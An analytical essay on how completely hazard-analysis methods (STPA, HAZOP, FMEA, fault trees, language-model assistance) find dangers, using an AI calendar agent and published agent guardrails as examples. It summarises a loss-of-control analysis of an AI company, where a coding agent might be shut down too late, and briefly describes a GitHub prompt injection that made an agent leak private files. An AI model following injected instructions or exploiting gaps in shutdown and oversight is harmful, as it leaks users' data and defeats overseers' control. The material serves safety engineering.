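| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 6 | 22 |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the three branches missing from the shortened one, and another 8% to other problems. Readers of the shortened tree should therefore have put 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there and divided most of the difference among the branches they could see. Another group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 23% under other problems when they should have put 61%.

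The mechanics gave a figure of 22%, when the right one would have been 44%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh, because on the same shortened tree the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with about 16% for the students. Expertise may have helped, although the groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members. Even so, the mechanics failed to account for more than half of what was missing from the tree.

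The participants may have had better reasons for their answers than the researchers allowed. Someone who thinks of a faulty starter might reasonably count it under the battery if no other branch is closer. A diagram that appears to come from an expert also carries some information about what matters, so relying on it is reasonable. But in a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. Putting faults under the wrong heading would not produce that result.

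The people in these experiments judged lists that someone else had written, so the results apply more to reviewers who approve incomplete lists than to analysts who write them. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important to participants when the researchers split it into two. A set of agent rules with six entries for `send_email` and none for `update_event` could therefore make email look like the main danger, and nothing in the rules would alert a reviewer that private details might leak through a meeting's description.

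## What a fully completed hazard table guarantees

In STPA's grid of commands and types of unsafe control action, an unanswered question shows up as an empty cell. A fault tree has no equivalent, so one with missing branches looks as finished as a complete one.

This is the best argument that STPA can produce a complete list. If the London hospital teams had used an STPA table, they could have overlooked missed doses only by leaving a visible blank in the row "give the dose", under the column "does not give the command". If analysts also consider every relevant context for every cell, there seems to be nothing left to overlook.

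### Thomas's formal version

Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, put this idea into mathematical form. A hazardous control action has four elements, (S, T, CA, C):

- S is the controller, such as a train's automatic door controller.
- T is the type, which is either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action, such as the command to open the doors.
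- C is the context, such as "the train is moving".

A context is one or more conditions, each assigning a value to a variable, such as "train motion: stopped". No variable may appear twice in the same context. The table has two extra columns for commands that come too early or too late.

The variables come from the hazards. Thomas lists three for the train: the doors close on someone, the doors open away from a platform, or people cannot get out in an emergency. The variables are therefore whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway. A program can then generate every combination of controller, type, command and context, and the engineers delete those that do not cause a listed hazard. Thomas argues that the engineers never have to add any combinations because the generated list already includes every hazardous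 control action.

The completed table translates directly into rules. The controller must not give a command in any context where giving it is hazardous, and must give it wherever withholding it is hazardous. For an AI agent, the first kind of rule would go on the blocklist and the second on the mustlist. The program can also detect contradictions, where giving and withholding the same command are both hazardous in the same context. It would report one if a cautious policy forbade every `send_email` after `list_events`, because withholding the email is also hazardous once the agent has moved a meeting.

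### The search for causes

The table shows when a command is unsafe but not why a controller would give it. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) describes applying STPA's older, looser procedure for finding causes to automated cars for a driving competition. It reports that completeness depended on the participants' expertise and imagination, and notes that other methods had drawn the same criticism.

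Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides the causes into four classes, according to where in the control loop the problem arises. For the calendar agent's leak to Bob, they could look like this:

| Location of the problem | General pattern | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The controller has correct information about the context and still gives the unsafe command | The appointment has a "private" label, but the agent quotes its title to Bob |
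| Feedback | The controller's information does not show the context | The label is missing |
| Control path | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it | The agent discards a draft, but the mail server has already queued it |
| Controlled process | The process does not receive the command but behaves as if it had | The agent sends nothing, but the calendar service notifies Bob automatically |

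The loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates the feedback class. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and the sensors in its feet registered the vibration. The computer treated this signal as a landing and switched off the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres per hour even though every part had worked as specified.

Four classes of cause and four types of unsafe control action give 16 patterns to check for each command. For a single control loop, few causes should fall outside the four classes. But the analyst still has to think of the specific causes within each class. Thomas recommends asking experts on the system or working through a standard model of a controller. The lists of common causes are incomplete and end with "etc."

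The same slides name 14 applications of the procedure and report that in every one it found critical causes people had overlooked, but they give no count of what it missed.

### Counting the calendar agent's cells

The calendar agent has three tools, which gives 12 cells with four types each. Suppose the analyst describes the context with five yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the person who will read the text attend the event it describes?
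2. Does the event's title reveal a private fact?
3. Has the user authorised sharing the event's details?
4. Has the event's time changed since the participants last heard about it?
5. Does the event start within the next hour?

Five such questions have 32 possible sets of answers, so the table grows to 12 × 32 = 384 combinations. At ten seconds each, an analyst could judge them all in just over an hour. None of the tools has a duration, so the duration column can be dropped, leaving 288 combinations.

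The disclosure of the medical appointment appears under "`send_email`, provided", where the answers to the first three questions are no, yes and no. The last two questions make no difference, so the disclosure accounts for four of the 384 combinations. The same answers under `update_event` cover the leak through a meeting's description, so an analyst who had completed this table could have written a rule for both routes.

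If nobody thinks of the second question, the table shrinks to 192 combinations, and the analyst can still fill in every one. The disclosure is then part of a broader case, in which the agent, without the user's permission, sends someone the details of an event they do not attend. An analyst who pictures a title such as "Budget review" may well mark this case as safe, because sharing such a title is a normal way to explain why a meeting has to move. The completed table would then omit the leak.

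A stricter analyst could mark the whole case as hazardous and stop the leak without thinking of medical appointments. Doshi and colleagues do something similar when they treat all details of an event as private from anyone who does not attend it. Broad categories have this advantage, but they also prevent the agent from mentioning the budget review. The analyst also has to realise that it matters who attends.

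Thomas's formal version partly addresses this problem. If the analyst lists "private information reaches the wrong person" as a hazard, the method requires a variable for whether the information is private. But if the list contains only double bookings and late notices, the program generates no combination that includes privacy, and the supposed superset omits the leak. The train example also depends on which hazards are listed. Keeping the doors shut at a platform counts as safe when nobody is in the doorway, but Thomas notes that it would count as hazardous if the analysis included inconvenience to passengers.

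Listing whole sequences of tool calls would avoid having to choose variables, but there are too many sequences to list. Three tools allow 3⁵ = 243 sequences of five calls, before counting the inputs to each call. If the agent can update any of ten events and email any of ten addresses, it has 21 options at each step, which makes more than four million sequences, even without counting the new time of the meeting or the wording of the email. Analysts therefore need a short list of context variables, with no guarantee that it includes the ones that matter.

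### What the guarantee covers

A completed table guarantees that someone has considered every combination of the listed controllers, commands, types and contexts against the listed losses and hazards. If all the judgements are also correct, the table contains every command that leads to a listed hazard in a listed context. This guarantee is useful, and brainstorming cannot provide it. But the table is complete only relative to a model, like Ladkin's completeness relative to a description, so the guarantee does not cover anything the model leaves out.

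Suppose a developer gives the calendar agent a fourth tool that posts messages in the company chat. The old table is still full, but it has no row for the new tool. Adding that row raises the number of combinations from 384 to 512 and the number of five-call sequences from 243 to 1,024. Doshi and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol makes it easy to add tools, which can interact in ways that are hard to anticipate. The labels they propose would help, because a rule that keeps private data out of every tool labelled "external write" would apply to the chat tool immediately, as long as its supplier had labelled it correctly.

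The list of stakeholders can also be too short. Suppose Bob's meeting needs a sign-language interpreter, who was booked by phone and isn't on the invitation. The agent moves the meeting and promptly emails every participant, as the second specification requires, but the interpreter gets no email and still turns up at noon. The analyst considered only the user and the participants, and so listed no loss for the interpreter. The table therefore correctly marks the agent's actions as safe by its own standards.

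Analysts can leave out controllers too. The calendar table lists only the agent, but the user is also a controller, because the user authorises the agent to share private details and may do so without reading the request. Similarly, people who use an AI tool for hazard analysis normally analyse an aircraft or an infusion pump, not the tool itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats the tool's own parts as controllers and finds further hazards, including two that a complete table for the infusion pump would not contain: a model call that leaves no log entry, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

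Two calls can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose meetings with Bob and Carla both clash with the medical appointment. The agent reads the calendar, sees that 3 p.m. is free, and moves Bob's meeting there, then Carla's. Either move alone would have been fine. Doshi and colleagues describe a more serious case on the software platform GitHub, where an attacker's instructions made an agent read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing text are both normal tasks for a coding agent.

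The table can handle such cases if the context includes what has already happened. If the analyst adds the variable "Has the agent already used this time slot?", the second move gets its own entry, which the analyst can mark as unsafe. Thomas's format allows such variables, but the analyst has to know which part of the history matters.

Finally, a judgement in a cell can be wrong or become wrong later. Thomas marks opening the doors of a moving train as hazardous even in an emergency, and adds the assumption that passengers can escape into the next car. If the operator later locks the doors between cars, someone has to reconsider that judgement, even though the table has not changed.

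### What a formal check adds

Doshi and colleagues used software to check their rules for the calendar agent. They described its tools, messages and execution steps in Alloy, a language for logical models, and labelled them for confidentiality and integrity. They then defined each hazardous flow as a true-or-false condition. For example, `private_leak` is true if private data reach a tool that is not authorised to receive them.

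The Alloy Analyzer searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed limit for one that makes such a condition true. Without rules, it quickly found examples, such as private data leaking into an external email, but it found none once the rules were added. The rules did not block everything, since the agent in the model could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants without a leak.

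This is considerably better than filling in a table by hand. The analyst only has to name the harmful outcome, and the software searches for ways to reach it, including combinations of calls that look harmless individually. It also avoids the errors an analyst might make from fatigue after filling in hundreds of cells. If the model recorded who can read each meeting's description, the software could find the leak through `update_event` even if nobody had thought of that route.

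The result is a proof that the named unsafe flows cannot occur in the model within that limit. Doshi and colleagues do not state the limit, and their result applies only to "the given tools". The model could also differ from the real system, for example if a calendar service labels a private event as public. The proof does not cover harms that no condition describes. The interpreter's wasted trip does not make `private_leak` true, so the software would not flag it. It could detect this harm only if someone thought of the interpreter and wrote a condition for it.

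### Different models of the same system

The table and the formal check both depend on a model of the system, and analysts draw different models. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, applied STPA to a water heater, a network of wireless sensors and an underwater vehicle, all of which adjust their own settings while running. They write that the control structure, which is STPA's model of the system, varies with the analyst's perspective and significantly affects the outcome. They did not test the size of this effect, but say they cannot rule out "widely different results" from different analysts. Drawing each control structure from a standard template helped them, partly because they had to go back to the source documents to check details.

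The analyses produced 8, 29 and 45 unsafe control actions. Diemert and Weber wrote only one or two causal scenarios for each because the number of possible combinations was too large. A full table of unsafe control actions therefore doesn't show that an STPA is complete, because causes are analysed in a separate step and most of them may remain unexplored.

They also distinguish between systems that choose from a fixed set of options, which engineers can check beforehand, and systems that generate new options while running. A calendar agent that may only fill in approved email templates resembles the first kind. If it writes its own emails, no table can list them all, so the analyst has to describe them by a few properties, such as whether they contain private details.

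System models also change during the analysis. In *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving*, the team revised the system's architecture several times because drawing the control structure revealed flaws. A hazard table based on an early version would have described a system the team no longer planned to build.

### Loss of control at an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to a much larger system, a generic AI company that uses an advanced coding agent on its own software. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The three controllers in its model are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. Between them they have seven control actions, such as shutting down the agent,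 changing its permissions or running shell commands.

The researchers found 22 unsafe control actions. In one, the safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because the company's approval procedure takes too long or an alert is stuck in a queue, even if the shutdown command itself works perfectly. Tests of the AI model alone would not reveal this danger, so the analysis is useful to developers.

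Nineteen of the table's 28 cells contain an entry. Seven of the nine blanks are in the duration column. The other two are harder to accept. One is for shell commands that come too early, too late or in the wrong order, although an agent could delete a folder before the backup has finished. The other is for the safety team replacing harmful output too late. The researchers call their results exploratory and say that they cover only a subset of the unsafe control actions that a full analysis would produce. The blanks also support the case for using a table, because a reader can spot gaps much more easily in a table than in an unstructured list.

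A filled cell may not be much use either, because broad rows and contexts make a table easier to complete but harder to enforce. For example, the main entry for shell commands is that the agent runs commands that exceed the scope of its task. This covers much of what a coding agent could do wrong on a computer, but a developer must work out which commands exceed the scope before turning the entry into a rule.

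All six losses in the analysis are the company's, such as stolen intellectual property, damage to its reputation or loss of control over its own code. The researchers deliberately left out losses to society, including loss of life, because including both would make the analysis too diffuse. This is reasonable for a company's internal analysis, but it puts the public in the same position as the interpreter, except where harm to outsiders also harms the company's finances, reputation or legal standing.

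The researchers also examined the company with two other methods. One looks for gaps in published safety frameworks, and for this they used a model with 15 controllers instead of three. The other looks at how everyday variation can add up. Its results suggested that safeguards could weaken together over months as staff grant exceptions and remove alerts that never seem to find anything. Each decision may be reasonable on its own, so an analyst who examines one command at a time could mark them all as safe. The researchers think other analysts would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources, and regard this as normal for such methods.

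Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, developed prompts to help analysts find the causes of loss of control. They limited their work to a simple control loop in normal operation, and did not fully address groups of AI agents, systems without a single controller, or AI systems that improve or modify themselves. They call it an open question whether the framework can be applied to artificial general intelligence. Self-modification is a particular problem for a table with a fixed list of commands. Even today's coding agents can write and run a script, which in effect gives them a new tool after the analyst has completed the table.

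## What more teams, language models and incident records add

When one analyst's model of a system leaves something out, another analyst's model may include it. Suppose each team finds any given hazard with probability *p*, independently of the other teams. One team misses the hazard with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* teams miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The share of hazards that at least one team can expect to find is therefore

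1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each team finds 35% of the hazards (*p* = 0.35), close to the 34% estimated for each London hospital team, two teams together would find 58% and five would find 88%.

Extra teams help much less if some hazards are hard for every team to find. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 100 hazards, each team has a 65% chance of finding each of 50 obvious hazards and a 5% chance of finding each of 50 obscure ones. One team still finds 35 on average, but two teams together find only about 49, and five find about 61.

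| Independent teams | Found if every hazard has probability 0.35 | Found if half have 0.65 and half 0.05 | Added by the last team in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 58 | 49 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 73 | 55 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 82 | 59 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 88 | 61 | 2.5 |

Five teams find nearly all the obvious hazards but only 23% of the obscure ones. Finding 95 of the 100 hazards takes 7 teams in the first case and 45 in the second.

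A team with different blind spots adds far more than another team of the same kind. In the earlier case where hazards obvious to one team are obscure to the other, each team finds 35 alone and the two find 67 together, which is more than five similar teams find together. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes a one-day radiotherapy exercise in which all the participants were medical physicists or radiation technologists, and warns that their lists may favour common events and technical steps. A second group from the same two professions would probably have the same bias, whereas a nurse might think of problems with the patient's care before and after treatment.

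Some hazards may be obscure to every available analyst. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, adds this to the formula for *k* people and one AI system working independently:

share found = 1 − *ρ* × *q*(shared) − (1 − *ρ*) × (1 − *q*(human))ᵏ × (1 − *q*(AI))

Here *ρ* measures how correlated the analysts' blind spots are, and *q*(shared) is the probability that a shared blind spot makes them all miss a hazard. The other two *q*s are the probability that one person finds it and the probability that the AI does. With Siddique's values of 0.3 for *ρ* and 0.4 for *q*(shared), the analysts can find at most 88% of hazards, however many analysts there are. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

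### Repeated studies of one plant

Companies with hazardous plants repeat their safety studies, so their records could show whether later teams still find anything. *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) describes ExxonMobil's refinery and petrochemical complex at Fawley in the United Kingdom. On units there with a long history of HAZOPs, each new study finds substantially fewer medium and higher risks. Kenny, who works on process safety at the site, takes this as a sign that the method works, because early studies find the larger risks and engineers then deal with them.

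That is probably part of the explanation, but finds would also fall if many hazards remained. In the second case in the table above, the fifth team adds only 2.5 hazards, although 39 are still undiscovered. Finds fall more slowly when all hazards are equally easy to find, and the fifth team then still adds about 6. A steep decline therefore shows that another study of the same kind will find little, but not how many hazards remain.

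In 2018 Fawley tried a different kind of study, in which the team reviewed near misses, operating data and what had changed since the last HAZOP. One unit had towers with safety valves that release into the open air, and alarms that warn when the liquid level is too high. The worst of these alarms had gone off 14 times since the previous risk assessment, often because of unplanned shutdowns, which now happened two or three times a year. Its sensor was also so low in the tower that operators might get used to hearing the alarm. The site had reduced testing of this alarm from several times a year to once every three or four years.

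The earlier assessment had rated the risk of overfilling a tower as low. The team concluded that overfilling was ten times as likely as the assessment had assumed and raised the rating to medium. The unit had eight similar towers, so this produced eight medium risks.

The previous HAZOP had already listed these hazards, and the operating data changed only the estimate of how likely they were. Kenny also notes that a study of changes misses whatever the earlier teams missed. The Fawley results are therefore good evidence that repeating one method can miss serious risks, but they don't show how many hazards are still missing from the list. The site has had no major accident in living memory, but such accidents are so rare that this would be likely even if every study had missed several possible causes.

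An AI agent's guardrail log could serve the same purpose as the alarm history. If the rule against emailing private data used to block one message a month and now blocks one a day, the list of hazards may still be correct, but someone should find out what has changed.

### How many analyses a hospital has time for

Few organisations could have five teams analyse the same process. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) describe introducing FMEA in the children's department of a Finnish university hospital. Over six months, 19 topics came up for analysis and staff completed eight. They had no time for seven others, the person in charge considered three unnecessary, and one unit was interested but had no suitable process.

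The eight teams had three to six members, including the researcher who led every meeting, and spent two to four hours on each process. They listed 59 failures, about seven per process, while each of the London teams listed 50 in six hours. The processes differed, so this doesn't prove that the Finnish teams missed more, but Färlin‐Helin and colleagues acknowledge that their count was low compared with earlier studies. Reports of past incidents prompted only one of the eight analyses.

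If returns fall as quickly as in the table, a fifth analysis of the same process adds far less than a first analysis of a neglected one. A hospital with five available teams should probably have each team analyse a different process, unless one process is much more dangerous than the rest.

### Five language models on the same systems

Language models could do the analysis that people lack time for. The experiments in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* cost tens of dollars in total. In the paper's tool, a language model names the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. Ordinary software then creates four cells for each command, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill every cell with an unsafe control action or explain why that type does not apply.

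The researchers ran the tool with models from five vendors on three systems: a car's automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The table shows the average for each system.

| Model | Unsafe control actions | Safety constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 177 |

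The software creates exactly four entries per command, and the published counts appear to include entries that a model marked as not applicable. Claude Sonnet 4's 183 entries therefore correspond to about 46 commands and GPT-4o's 45 to about 11. The researchers interpret the longer lists as more thorough, but the lists differ mainly because the models divided the system more or less finely, a step that came before the search for unsafe actions. This could still matter, because a finer division may expose dangers that would otherwise be missed.

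The models also seem to have differed on which cells apply. The tool writes a constraint only for cells that apply, so the gap between the two columns suggests that GPT-4o marked about a fifth of its cells as not applicable and Claude Sonnet 4 about 3%.

The models' lists of losses were similar but differed in important details. For the emergency brake, the researchers print the lists from four vendors' models, and all four include deaths in collisions. Three also mention harm from needless braking. Llama's does not, although its general entry for collisions would cover a crash caused by needless braking.

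The researchers measured how well entries matched for only one pair of models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. One program compared wording and treated two entries as the same if they shared at least 40% of their distinct words, ignoring very common words. It matched 22% of the unsafe control actions and 20% of the hazards. A second program compared meanings and matched 75% of the unsafe control actions and 71% of the hazards.

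Any estimate of what both models missed would depend mostly on which of these two match rates is used. For two lists of 48 entries, capture-recapture estimates a total of 216 with the first rate and 64 with the second. The first rate is too low because it misses paraphrases, and the researchers describe the second as an upper bound. Comparing meanings can wrongly match unsafe control actions. For example, "provides the brake command during landing" and "does not provide the brake command during landing" share a topic but describe opposite dangers. Both models also come from OpenAI, so even real agreement between them would be weak evidence that the list is complete.

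The tool also analysed itself. Using Claude Opus 4.8, it produced 156 cells, or four for each of 39 commands, and marked none as not applicable. A full grid shows thoroughness only if all four types make sense for every command. One type, stopping too soon or lasting too long, doesn't apply to any of the calendar agent's tools. It does apply to some of the analysis tool's commands, since a model can stop halfway through writing a list of hazards, but it is harder to see how emailing a report could last too long. Some of the grid is therefore probably padding. Nobody knows how much, because no safety engineers have scored the results independently.

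Combining several models added little by the researchers' own measure, which was a search of the self-analyses for keywords related to 29 themes, such as keeping a log of every model call. Claude Sonnet 4 alone covered 25 themes, and adding three other models did not raise that number. However, the search could not detect hazards outside the themes chosen in advance, so the other models may have contributed something it missed.

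### Models' lists compared with experts' lists

Early tests of language models found many errors. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater. They found something useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%, and the answers got worse as the heater became more complex. They also told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events besides the ones they had named, because without this instruction it suggested others, such as the water in the tank freezing. Someone checking a list for gaps would want those suggestions.

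Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate for STPA without human intervention. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini each carried out an analysis alone.

Later studies found very different false-positive rates. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), reviewers judged 39 of 50 LLM-generated unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. However, the system analyzed was an aircraft brake from the STPA handbook, so the published analysis may have been in the model's training data.

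In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write HAZOP worksheets from the same plant diagram. The worksheets closely resembled an expert's, with similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A high similarity score evidently does not mean that a model found the expert's hazards. If developers turned every scenario into a rule, most rules would guard against events that could not happen as described. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so current models might do considerably better.

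In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from the car industry, all involving a motor that delivers force the driver did not ask for. They gave the models this malfunction and a driving situation, and asked what could happen and who could get hurt. Another language model scored the answers against experts' answers, and its scores agreed well with those of certified engineers.

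After seeing a few worked examples, the models scored between 0.96 and 1.00 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. None scored above 0.20 for the chain of events that leads to harm in the given situation, often because they left out important details of the situation. This is a problem for rule writers, since an action is often unsafe only in a particular context. The experts had already supplied the malfunction, so the test does not show whether the models would have thought of it.

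The models in this test were also poor at rating risks. They sometimes put a case that needed special safety requirements into the class that needs none, and the rate of this error rose from 15% to 41% when Wu and colleagues asked them to reason step by step.

The best evidence that language models can add to an expert list comes from *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026). Experts had already carried out two failure mode and effects analyses of radiotherapy planning software, listing 68 failures in one and 290 in the other. Staff with at least three years' experience of the software then used four models to generate 190 candidate failures. The team rejected 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and removed 67 duplicates, leaving 79 that were in neither earlier analysis.

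The experts scored three of the 79 above the threshold for high risk. In the first two, people neglected a check because they assumed that the software or a colleague had done it. In the third, the clinic had not assigned anyone to check the outlines that the software draws on the patient's scan. The highest-ranked, a skipped quality check, is close to an entry in an earlier FMEA, but Nair and colleagues count it as new because the cause is different. Medical staff at two centres in South Africa considered the top risks plausible, but said their own procedures already reduced some of them.

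It is unclear how much of this the models contributed, because the people guiding them knew the software well. Another group of experts might also have found dozens of new failures without models, but the study had no such group for comparison. It also doesn't report how many of the experts' earlier findings the models missed. The models were little use for ranking the failures by risk, because their rankings matched the experts' only slightly better than chance.

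Using several models does not help with a hazard that all of them overlook. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on readings from several sensors. The models were almost perfect at recognising a single reading above its limit, but they consistently gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high at once and each was still below its limit. Two tool calls that are harmless separately but harmful together present a similar difficulty.

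How many hazards people find themselves may also depend on when they see the AI's list. Siddique compares having the AI write the first draft with having a person write it, assuming that a person working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the AI goes first, the reviewer spends most of the time checking the AI's entries, tends to think in its categories, and may doubt any danger it did not mention. Managers may also cut the schedule. With Siddique's assumed values for these effects, the reviewer finds only about 9% of the hazards the AI missed, and together they find 68%. If the person makes a list first and then asks the AI for gaps, they find 90%.

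The 17-point loss in the first arrangement is based on assumptions, not an experiment. Some loss is plausible, because the mechanics in the car experiment also failed to notice much of what was missing from an incomplete fault tree. A developer can easily avoid the problem by writing their own list before looking at the model's.

### What incidents add to a list

An incident can reveal a danger even if nobody had thought of it. Suppose Bob reports that he read about the medical appointment in a meeting's description, which the `send_email` rule does not cover. The developer adds a rule for `update_event` and checks which other tools could pass on the same information. If the new rule blocked only the words Bob saw, it would miss other private appointments.

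Incident records can also fill gaps before an analysis is finished. When the London hospital teams met, their incident database already contained the missed doses that both teams overlooked. An organisation with few incidents of its own can use findings from others. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* combines failures from many FMEAs in one database and lets users submit new ones. Radiotherapy staff in several countries rated the toolkit useful, but nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better analyses.

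Many incidents never reach such a database. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues list fear of personal consequences, guilt and lack of time among the reasons hospital staff do not report incidents. Siddique writes that companies usually keep their incident databases private because of legal liability and intellectual property.

The incident reports that do exist are hard to sort. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* checks an expert-compiled list of security risks against a large collection of AI incidents. Of the incidents its automatic classifier assigned to one risk, 93% belonged there, but for another risk only 13% did. A developer who trusted the classifier's count for the second risk would greatly overestimate how often that problem occurs.

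Language models can use past incidents to suggest new scenarios. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a system that does this with NASA's collection of aviation safety reports. The reports show which factors tend to occur together, such as bad weather and an instruction from air traffic control. Giving the model a few examples made its scenarios about 52% more valid on average than giving it none, but experts still have to review them.

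A model's answers can be incomplete even when they are based on real events. *HARNESS* (2025) describes a system that uses past events to write risk reports for hazardous work at US Department of Energy sites. GPT-4 rated 20 of its reports and gave them an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 3 for completeness. The test was small, and a language model was the only judge. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a report can describe documented events accurately and omit what nobody has documented.

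Incident records are least helpful for rare disasters. Suppose an agent causes a disaster once in a million tasks on average. A developer who logs 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing none. If 10,000 customers then each run the agent 1,000 times, they can expect ten disasters in total.

Near misses are more common than accidents, but someone has to recognise what they might lead to. The team at Fawley understood what repeated high-level alarms could mean because they knew about the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. That explosion happened when operators overfilled a similar tower during start-up. If a type of disaster has never happened anywhere, developers need an analysis of how it could happen before they can tell which events in their logs are near misses.

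## How lists of AI hazards and agent rules perform when compared and tested

Published lists of AI risks leave out much of what other lists include. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison of these lists, collects risks from published frameworks and sorts them into categories such as fraud, overreliance on AI and breaches of privacy. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, in 24 categories. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 categories, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

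If each framework covered eight categories chosen at random, any two would share between two and three on average, or about a third of each list. The true agreement is probably higher, because some topics appear in more frameworks than others. In the 2024 version, according to MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, 63% of frameworks mentioned unfair discrimination and 61% mentioned breaches of privacy, while 12% mentioned competition between AI developers. But the categories are broad, so two frameworks that both mention privacy may cover different risks. Slattery and colleagues point out that one may refer to a model leaking its training data and another to government surveillance.

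The database has grown quickly, but average coverage has barely changed. Its first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The average framework then covered 34% of 23 categories, and the most comprehensive one covered 70%. The database now has more than twice as many risks but only one more category, and average coverage is 33%. New frameworks therefore seem mostly to add detail to known categories. This is only mildly reassuring, because Slattery and colleagues adjusted their categories until the risks fitted. A category such as "lack of capability or robustness" is also broad enough to include many dangers that nobody has described yet.

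Some of the gaps are deliberate. Thirteen of the frameworks focus on large language models and ten on generative AI, and a list for chatbots need not cover robots. The counts also depend on how the researchers sorted the risks. They did not sort every risk twice, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would put the same risks in the same categories.

These figures are only indirect evidence about agents' actions. The calendar agent's leak of a medical appointment belongs under privacy, one of the most common categories, but a framework could cover privacy thoroughly without giving a developer any reason to check what `update_event` writes into a meeting's description. Other categories, such as governance failure and the concentration of power, don't describe anything a guardrail could block. Slattery and colleagues attribute only 42% of the risks to an AI system's decisions or actions,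 and most of the rest to people. An average of 8 out of 24 categories therefore doesn't mean that a typical set of agent rules misses two-thirds of the dangerous actions, and a framework that includes all 24 could still miss most of them.

Laws and policies are no easier to turn into rules for tool calls. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project that sorted more than 1,000 AI governance documents by the risks they cover and other criteria. But a guardrail enforcing even a clear ban on using AI for fraud would still need a way to identify fraudulent emails.

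### Rule sets tested on agents

Researchers test guardrails by giving an agent dangerous tasks and counting how many the rules stop. A guardrail's recall is the share of unsafe actions it catches, and a false alarm is a safe action it blocks.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing agent rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to extract rules from policy documents, such as the EU's AI Act and a company handbook, then looks up the rules that apply to each action and checks them one by one. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to translate a developer's written rules into code that checks another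 agent's work.

| Rules and benchmark | Who wrote the rules | Link between rules and test cases | Unsafe cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec on RedCode-Exec (writing and running code) | Researchers | They wrote a rule for each of the benchmark's 25 types of risk | 91% | 17% of flagged programs were harmless |
| AgentSpec on RedCode-Exec | OpenAI's model o1 | It saw the risk descriptions and 75 of the 750 cases | 87% of the other cases | Not reported |
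| AgentSpec on SafeAgentBench (household robot) | Researchers | They worked from the benchmark's risk descriptions | All | Completed safe tasks fell from 59% to 54% |
| AgentSpec on SafeAgentBench | o1 | It saw ten guidelines taken from the benchmark and 25 of the 250 cases | 96% of the other cases | Probably 29% of blocked tasks |
| ShieldAgent on ShieldAgent-Bench (websites) | GPT-4o, from policy documents | Every unsafe case breaks an extracted rule | 90% of broken rules | 4.8% of safe cases |
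| GuardAgent on EICU-AC (hospital records) | Clinicians and ChatGPT | The rules define which cases are unsafe | 97–98% | None |
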